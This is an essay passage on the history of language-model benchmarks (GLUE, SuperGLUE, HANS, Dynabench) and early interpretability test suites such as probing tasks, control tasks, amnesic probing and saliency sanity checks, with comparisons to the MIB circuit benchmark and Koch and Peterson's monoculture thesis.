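Leaderboards could adopt some of the same checks. MIB already compares entries with randomly chosen circuits, but those circuits come from the trained model, so the comparison doesn't test whether a method would find an equally good circuit in an untrained one. Since entrants upload finished circuits, the organisers would need to ask for a second set from randomised copies of each model, or for code they could run themselves, to test this.

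## What GLUE and SuperGLUE did to language research

Language researchers had outgrown two shared benchmarks before MIB appeared in 2025. GLUE was released in April 2018, and by January 2021 its harder successor, SuperGLUE, could no longer separate the best models. Both ranked language models rather than explanations of them, but their history is complete enough to show what a leaderboard can do for a field.

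### GLUE's first fifteen months

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into one test. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether a film review is positive. Three involve judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. The other four involve natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

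Entrants ran their systems on the test sentences and uploaded the answers, so any kind of system could take part. For four of the tasks, the correct answers had never been public. The website scored each task and averaged the nine scores with equal weight:

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

A pronoun task with 146 test questions counted as much toward the GLUE score as a set of 391,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Some training sets were also small, with as few as 634 examples. Wang, Singh and colleagues wanted to favour models that could apply a general knowledge of English to tasks with little training data.

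The best GLUE baseline scored 70.0 using ELMo, a set of word representations learned from unlabelled text. Learning from such text before training on a particular task is called pretraining. Two new pretrained models soon did better. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 and their own model, BERT, scored 80.5.

| Date | Entry | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
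| April 2018 | Best baseline, with ELMo | 70.0 |
| October 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | Crowdworkers | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | Best entry | 88.4 |

The crowdworkers' score comes from *Human vs. Muppet*, by Nangia and Bowman (2019). They hired people without special training, who practised on 20 examples of each task and had to get at least 65% of them right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and the score was based on the majority answer.

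Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance on GLUE conservative. BERT had trained on 364,000 Quora question pairs, and its F1 score on that task was 12.6 points higher than the crowdworkers'. On examples where all five workers agreed, people led BERT by 10.2 points overall, compared with 6.6 on the full sample. When BERT had at most 500 training examples per task, its overall score fell to 68.5.

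Models passed the crowdworkers within weeks, partly because of gains on the pronoun task. No system had beaten the 65.1% accuracy that comes from always giving the more common answer on that task. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that several groups then found a way to generate extra training examples, which raised the best accuracy to 90.4%. That increase adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average, and BigBird had trailed the crowdworkers by only 3.2 points. The pronoun task's 146 questions may therefore largely explain why models appeared to outperform people.

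### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues asked other researchers for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on people and on BERT, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. The final suite, SuperGLUE, had eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. In one example, Mark tells Pete many lies, Pete puts them in a book, and the model must work out who "should have been more truthful". People answered such questions perfectly, while BERT scored slightly lower than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

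The best baseline scored 71.5 overall on SuperGLUE, and people scored 89.8. The rules limited entrants to six submissions a month to protect the private test data.

The 18.3-point gap closed in less than two years. In January 2021, VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had passed the human baseline. Samuel Bowman, who had helped create both suites, said there was no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect much further progress. The benchmark was saturated, meaning top scores were so close to the ceiling that it no longer separated entries. Microsoft's researchers said their model was still far from understanding language as people do.

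### What the leaderboards contributed

GLUE made it easy to see which designs were falling behind. Its first results compared ELMo with CoVe, another set of word representations, learned by training a translation system. Adding ELMo to one of the baseline networks raised its score from 65.6 to 70.0, while adding CoVe lowered it to 63.1. GenSen, the best of the ready-made systems for turning a sentence into a single list of numbers, scored 66.2.

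Researchers could also use the scores for separate tasks to guess why a design was weak. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) describes a model that matched one competitor overall but did much worse on some sentence-pair tasks. The paper notes that BERT trained on pairs of sentences while its own model trained on whole paragraphs, and suggests matching the training text more closely to the final tasks.

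Devlin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. GPT reads from left to right, so each word can draw only on the words before it. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. The researchers built a smaller BERT of the same size as GPT and compared averages without the pronoun task:

| Model | Parameters | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 110 million | 75.1 |
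| BERT-base | 110 million | 79.6 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 82.1 |

Tripling BERT's size added 2.5 points. The other 4.5 points are the gap between GPT and the smaller BERT, which was the same size as GPT. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of BERT's design, because BERT had also trained on Wikipedia and GPT had not.

Much of the progress would probably have happened without GLUE. ELMo and CoVe came before it, and Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT on other benchmarks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues themselves credited the progress to larger models, more computing power, more data and better designs. GLUE gave the developers of GPT and BERT a shared way to show that one pretrained model could handle many tasks, which probably helped the approach spread faster. Nobody can say how much faster, because there was no comparable field without a leaderboard.

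Early GLUE scores could also mislead. In late 2018 they favored BERT's design over GPT's, but most later chatbots are based on models that, like GPT, read text from left to right. This gives some support to the worry that leaderboards push researchers toward the same methods.

### High scores without the ability

GLUE included a separate set of 1,100 inference examples, which experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. Results on this set did not count towards the ranking. In July 2019, the best GLUE score was above the human baseline, but models reached only 0.42 on this set, where people scored 0.80 and guessing would score 0.

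One reason for the difference was how researchers had built the main datasets. For SNLI, a large inference dataset, and MultiNLI, which is part of GLUE, crowdworkers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three more, called hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that must be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to label the hypotheses without seeing the premises. This should work no better than guessing, because whether one sentence follows from another depends on both.

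| Dataset | Always giving the most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The crowdworkers had taken shortcuts that left clues, which Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts. Workers often wrote a false sentence by adding "nobody" or "no". "Cat" also suggested a false sentence, probably because many of the photographs described in SNLI's premises showed dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" suggested a true one. Workers may have picked up these words from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

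Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which this classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. The difference doesn't prove that the model was using the clues, because some easy examples also involve real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

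BERT seems to have depended less on these clues than an older recurrent model did. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI's test questions, and BERT's accuracy dropped to 35.5%, about the same as always giving one label. The recurrent model still got 45.2%.

But BERT used a different shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models judged whether a premise implied a hypothesis by checking whether the hypothesis reused the premise's words. This rule usually works. Among MultiNLI's training examples where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. It fails when the same words describe a different event, since "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

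McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates for a test called HANS. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The test also covers two narrower versions of the rule. The first is that a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The second is that a premise implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

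| Test of BERT | Accuracy when the shortcut works | Accuracy when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it was never right when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample of HANS right and linguists got 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

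McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to BERT's training data. Its accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category, while its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI scores therefore barely distinguished a model that used the shortcut from one that had learned to avoid it. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT sometimes failed completely when tested on those types.

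### Criticisms and proposed repairs

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compared what leaderboards reward with what users of language models want. A leaderboard rewards an improvement only if it changes an entry's rank, but any improvement can help a user. Suppose a simple model gets 78% on a task, a somewhat larger one 81%, and a huge one 92%. Many people would be happy with a small, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard.

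Most leaderboards also ignored the computing resources a model needed, its reliability on unusual inputs and its fairness to different groups. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged that researchers built smaller models anyway, such as DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than BERT and kept 97% of its performance. They proposed that leaderboards require entrants to report size, speed and energy use, and let visitors choose how much weight to give each. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built Dynaboard, a platform that runs the submitted models itself, so it can measure memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy.

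Bowman became one of the sharpest critics of the kind of benchmark he had helped create. Bowman, in the 2020 talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, doubted that anyone could soon build another suite like GLUE, and asked whether models were improving faster than people's ability to write hard tests. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out four criteria for a good benchmark:

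- A higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the whole task.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any improvement that matters.
- The scoring should not favour socially biased models.

Ambiguous labels can make models look better than people. Speakers may reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". A model trained on thousands of labels can learn which answer most people give, while each person gives only their own opinion.

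Benchmarks need larger test sets as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimated that a few thousand examples can reveal an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors but takes about a hundred times as many examples to detect. They calculated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

Rules about bias were hard to enforce. SuperGLUE required entrants to run a gender bias test before seeing their scores, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE results left out the bias score.

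In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues proposed replacing fixed tests with ones that change as models improve. A person writes an example and immediately sees whether a current model gets it wrong. Other people check that the example is fair. Researchers can then train a better model on the collected examples and start another round. Across the first four tasks, people found confirmed model errors in 33% to 44% of their attempts, even on sentiment analysis, which some researchers considered solved. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the Dynabench platform to make new tasks easier to set up.

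Bowman and Dahl objected that this method can reward models for being different instead of better. If the model used to collect the examples misunderstands passive sentences but handles negation well, the test will contain many passives and few negations. A new model with the opposite weakness could then score much higher without making fewer mistakes overall.

Kiela and colleagues recommended using several kinds of model to collect examples, keeping the examples from earlier rounds, and adding ordinary text. They conceded that no test can anticipate the mistakes of future models. In an earlier project of this kind, each example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, though Kiela and colleagues hoped the tests would last longer.

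### Likenesses and differences

Atticus Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu both worked on Dynabench and later built benchmarks for interpretability. Geiger co-led MIB, and Wu led AxBench. MIB shares many features with GLUE and SuperGLUE, including private test data, limited submissions and a public ranking. It has also had some of the same problems. Its most familiar tasks were close to saturation from the start, whereas GLUE's best baseline began 17 points below the crowdworkers. A circuit can raise its CPR by amplifying the model's preference, much as a language model can raise its score by using the word "nobody" as a cue. MIB's private set of colour questions has 50 items, even fewer than GLUE's pronoun test.

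GLUE placed fewer limits on what researchers could submit than probing suites or MIB did. It required only answers, while probing suites required activations and MIB accepts only explanations that fit its submission format.

The most important difference between GLUE and MIB is the standard they score against. GLUE used human labels, which did not depend on how any system worked. Researchers could also measure how often people disagreed with a label and set a human baseline. For ordinary models, MIB has no such labels and checks circuits by patching, which many of the methods it ranks also rely on. If patching gives a misleading picture of the model, the method and the test may share the error.

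This also makes shortcuts harder to expose. McCoy and colleagues could write sentences on which BERT's shortcut gave the wrong answer because anyone who reads English can tell whether the doctor paid the actor. To build a similar test for a circuit finder, researchers need networks in which a circuit can score well on faithfulness without matching the true mechanism. They must also know that mechanism in advance, which usually means building it into the network themselves.

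## Probing suites and the first benchmarks for explanations

Interpretability researchers built shared test suites in 2018 and 2019, before Olah and colleagues launched the circuits programme in 2020. These suites were for probes and for saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input a model relied on. Alex Wang and Samuel Bowman, two of GLUE's creators, worked on one of them. Other researchers soon found that high scores could have more than one cause, and their criticism helped turn the field towards experiments that change a model's activations.

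### Ten tasks for a sentence vector

Many language systems of the time turned each sentence into an embedding, a single list of numbers meant to represent the whole sentence. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested what information these embeddings retain. They compared three network designs on ten probing tasks, testing each design both untrained and after each of seven kinds of training. Every network started from the same ready-made word vectors, and every probe had the same design and trained on 100,000 sentences. They ranked the networks and training methods by the probes' accuracy on 10,000 new sentences.

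The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts. Longer sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so the researchers sampled sentences to break this link. In the tense task, no target verb in the test sentences was also a target in training. The table shows accuracy for one of the three designs, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, and for a simple average of the word vectors.

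| What the probe predicts | Average of word vectors | Untrained network | Network trained to translate into French | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 66.6% | 73.3% | 80.1% | 100% |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 98.0% |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% | 84.0% |
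| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Singular or plural object | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| Whether one noun or verb is out of place | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Whether two clauses are in the wrong order | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% | 85.0% |

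Training the network to translate improved most scores, but the untrained network scored nearly as well on several tasks and slightly better at spotting a word out of place. Averaging the word vectors did well on tense because the main verb shares its tense with most of the other verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences.

Some networks exceeded the upper bound. For tense and four other grammatical tasks, the labels came from an automatic parser, and the bound was the share of labels that a linguistically trained author judged correct. A network trained to reproduce the same parser's trees scored 95.1% on the subject task, where the bound was 88%. Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had learned the parser's mistakes. That conclusion can't explain why the word average beat the bound for tense. Either some of the mistakes were predictable from the words alone, or the bound was too low, since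 it was estimated from 200 sentences per task.

Conneau and colleagues hoped their suite would become a standard tool, but they did not want people to build networks just to top it. They had some reason for caution, since networks trained on inference between sentences did best on practical tasks but did worse on most of the probing tasks than networks trained to translate.

### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) examined the activations for individual words and phrases. Their method, edge probing, gives a probe the activations for only one or two marked parts of a sentence. For "Mary pushed John", the probe might receive those for "pushed" and "John" and have to predict that John is the one pushed. It doesn't receive the activations for "Mary", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the activations for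 the other two words.

The suite converted eight standard tasks to this format, from tagging parts of speech to finding what a pronoun refers to. The researchers kept the language models frozen and used one probe design and one metric, F1, throughout. BERT-large averaged 87.3, the smaller BERT 86.3, ELMo and GPT both 84.4, and CoVe 78.1. This ranking is close to the models' order on GLUE.

A second probe received only each model's word vectors, before the model had processed the context. For ELMo, context added 15.4 points for labelling phrases and 13.6 for grammatical relations between words. It added at most 4.7 points for subtler aspects of meaning, such as whether someone was aware of doing something, and nothing for a set of difficult pronouns. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encoded syntax better than meaning. Classifying how two things are related was an exception,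 gaining 22.1 points, but a single word such as "caused" often reveals the answer in that task.

The suite also gave early evidence about which layers hold the most relevant information. The average score rose by 1 to 3 points when the probe could use a weighted mix of all the layers in BERT or GPT instead of mainly the top one. The researchers inferred that the most relevant information was in the middle layers. They also tested a version of ELMo with random weights in place of the learned ones above the word vectors, and it still produced a little under 30% of the gain from context.

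### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that labels parts of speech correctly may be using information the model computed, or it may simply recognise each word and have learned which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe could learn on its own.

They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the 45 real tags are. If "run" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined

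selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to the first layer of ELMo, using a linear probe and probes with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
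| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking that layer to 10 units greatly reduced accuracy on the random tags and had almost no effect on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the arbitrary rule (93.0%) than on the real dependencies (92.3%).

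Selectivity could reverse a comparison between layers. Several groups had found that probes identified parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, 97.2% to 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, 31.4 to 26.0. They suggested that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, so the probe can rely more on memorization. They described the second layer's advantage in selectivity as consistent across probes and tasks, but their table shows that the simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first layer for the grammatical task, 6.7 to 6.2.

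Control tasks drew objections too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task. The best possible solution is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Yet the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that random tags must be absent from the activations. If the activations identify a word, they already contain, in a sense, any tag that depends only on that word.

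*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, proposes scoring probes by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, instead of by accuracy. This measure reflects a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so it can distinguish two equally accurate probes when one has to memorise far more.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

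Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear probe with weights W, then projected the activations h onto the directions it ignored, using a matrix P for which

WPh = 0

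Removing the directions a probe uses stops that probe from detecting the property, but another probe may detect it in different directions. The researchers therefore repeated the process until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words. The figure is so high because this version of the experiment included the words in BERT's input.

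| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
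| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase more easily than grammatical relations, but removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer did not make BERT's predictions worse. BERT may have used this information earlier, since removing it from the middle layers reduced accuracy when the model had to predict hidden words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

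Removing information about the 12 parts of speech from BERT hurt its predictions of hidden words, most of all small grammatical words. Accuracy fell by 66 percentage points for determiners such as "the", but by only 9 for nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. With hidden words, the targeted and random removals both left accuracy at 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, that identical result gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. When they gave the model the correct relations and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also removed other information.

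Elazar and colleagues also reconsidered an influential claim from a second paper by Tenney and others, that BERT processes language in the order of a traditional pipeline, with parts of speech in the early layers. Probes could identify parts of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, where it reduced performance by 41 points. The two results are not strictly comparable because the earlier work used the larger BERT, but the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the one where it matters most.

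*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) brought these criticisms together. Researchers had treated a good probe score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the terms. Belinkov thought that probes with proper controls could support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one model than from another, but that only interventions could show what a model uses. Interventions had given mixed results, though in one earlier study, using a probe to adjust a model's activations improved its grammar on difficult sentences, which suggested that the probe had found something the model used.

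Belinkov also noted that a probe can find only properties someone has thought to label, and that few probing studies had led to better models.

### Testing heatmaps and highlighted text

Saliency methods went through a similar reassessment. People had often judged them by whether the highlighted regions looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it had to memorise. A useful map should change a great deal in both cases.

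Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the map's values had changed completely.

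The test's result turned out to depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained one network to identify the first and another to identify the second. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted the object each network was trained to identify. Adebayo and colleagues had therefore shown that a convincing picture is not evidence that the method works, but not that the method always fails.

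In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted to rank methods that mark which pixels in an image are important to a network. The usual test was to erase the marked pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy fell. But the network had never seen images full of blanks in training, and that alone could cause errors. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), erases the marked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new network. If accuracy still falls, the pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

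Erasing a random 90% of each image reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Under ROAR, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. Squaring the values from the three basic methods, which discards their signs, also raised their results slightly above random, so their failure may partly reflect how ROAR ranked positive and negative values.

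ROAR required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, but it did not settle which explanations were right. On photographs of birds, the best scores came from the two combining methods applied to guided backpropagation, whose maps had barely changed with the network's weights. The retrained network also differs from the one being explained, so ROAR partly measures where the useful pixels are, whether or not the original network used them. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels.

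Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an attribution map without consulting the model or the data often raised its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They traced the improvement to ROAR's bias toward blurry maps, so smoothing the maps could improve a method's ranking.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, followed GLUE's example and combined seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of medical trials. People had marked the passages that justified each answer, and a model had to give both an answer and its supporting passages. The suite separated two qualities that earlier evaluations had often blurred. A plausible explanation matches the passages people chose, while a faithful one identifies what the model relied on. One measure of faithfulness, comprehensiveness,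 is

m(x) − m(x without r)

where m is the probability the model gives its answer, x is the text and r is the highlighted passage. If deleting the passage lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6.

This measure has the weakness Hooker and colleagues had identified, because removing words from a text may change a model's output for reasons unrelated to those particular words. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics, which is partly why they published the test answers. They preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board" because no single score decided the order.

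### Causal tests and the return of old faults

These cases were a strong argument for intervention. Changing a model's activations can show that it doesn't use a property a probe finds in them, and changing its weights can show that a heatmap doesn't depend on the model. Belinkov also turned to intervention, working with Jesse Vig and others in 2020 on a study of gender bias that intervened inside language models without using probes. Belinkov later helped write MIB, which scores circuits by activation patching. Criticism of probes was not the only reason researchers adopted interventions, since Olah's group had come to them through comparisons with natural science.

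The problem that Hewitt and Liang identified persisted with interventions and underlies the doubts about the nonlinear methods in MIB's shared task. A control similar to selectivity would run the same search for an arbitrary variable and subtract that score from the score for the real one.

Comparisons with untrained networks were already common in 2018 and 2019, when Conneau, Tenney and Adebayo all used them. A shared benchmark can keep a good control in use by including it, but MIB left this one out, and a paper on "dead salmons" argued for it again in 2025.

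Interventions can also be imprecise, as Elazar and colleagues found when they removed grammatical relations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes the same problem with newer methods. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. According to the paper, causal claims are still easier to prove wrong than heatmaps, which often do little more than suggest an idea.

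### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use probes, often as one part of a larger experiment. Google DeepMind's team used them to detect harmful prompts, and the sae-probes metric uses them to compare sparse autoencoders. Researchers also still use probes for their original purpose in languages that the early suites didn't cover. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random parts of speech to the words in MasakhaPOS, a dataset of African languages, to measure how much of its probes' accuracy comes from memorising words.

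The older checks are also still in use. Barez and colleagues recommend selectivity in their November 2026 survey, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats Adebayo's layer-by-layer randomisation to test a new image classifier's maps.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probes with patching. Its probes are trained to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 original probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

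## Whether common tests narrowed the range of methods

Most of the newer benchmarks rank circuits, feature dictionaries or auditing tools, but researchers still use probes, so a method can survive without a leaderboard of its own. Finding out whether leaderboards reduced the variety of methods would require counting the methods in use each year and working out why any of them declined. Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who study how science is organised, have attempted something like this for AI research as a whole.

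### The monoculture thesis

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) follows AI research from 1956 to 2021. It argues that benchmarks helped turn the field into a monoculture, with a handful of organisations, one line of research (building ever-larger deep learning models) and one measure of success (predictive accuracy).

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the government programme managers who brought formal evaluation into the field, and read archives and old conference papers. They also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topics for keywords for five approaches to AI, then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate how fast new papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed. They conclude that the growth of deep learning held back the alternatives.

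Before common tests, AI research had many approaches and no way to choose between them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human thinking, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many interacting modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built neural networks. The US defence research agency DARPA gave a few leading groups large grants with few conditions, starting with $2.2 million for MIT in 1963. In the 1980s its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so, according to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched the speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness.

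AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written rules) failed to do what their promoters had promised. DARPA then began to pay for narrow tasks such as machine translation, each with a dataset and a score. Koch and Peterson describe this as a move from organic evaluation, in which researchers slowly reach agreement through peer review and citation, to formal evaluation, in which a central body picks one or two qualities and measures them. Formal evaluation is faster and clearer, but it leaves out any quality the central body did not pick, whereas researchers evaluating work organically can weigh novelty, simplicity and explanatory power against each other.

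Publication counts can't separate the effect of benchmarks from the effect of deep learning working better. The timing also doesn't fit the simple claim that benchmarks narrow the range of methods. By Koch and Peterson's dates, AI had about 25 years of benchmarking before deep learning took over, and in those years the new tests helped outsiders, bringing a wave of statistical methods into a field that symbolic reasoning had dominated. Koch and Peterson attribute the later takeover to large datasets, faster computing and investment by technology companies, and they credit the loss of autonomy with much of the field's most dramatic progress.

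A revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as symbiotic. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large deep learning models are unusually accurate. These models are also hard to understand, so other scientists have difficulty judging them by anything except their scores.

Only part of this applies to interpretability. Peer reviewers can still follow Wang and colleagues' argument about the Name Mover Heads and disagree with it. But nobody can read through the 65,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) this way, and SAE researchers did come to depend on scores.

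### Concentrated datasets and stable rankings

Researchers have also concentrated on fewer datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied papers from 2015 to 2020 using Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. If researchers use five datasets 20 times each, G is 0. If they use one of them 96 times and the other four once each, G is 0.76. Koch, Denton and colleagues found that concentration had increased within most research tasks. When they grouped the uses by the institution that created each dataset, G rose above 0.80, and twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

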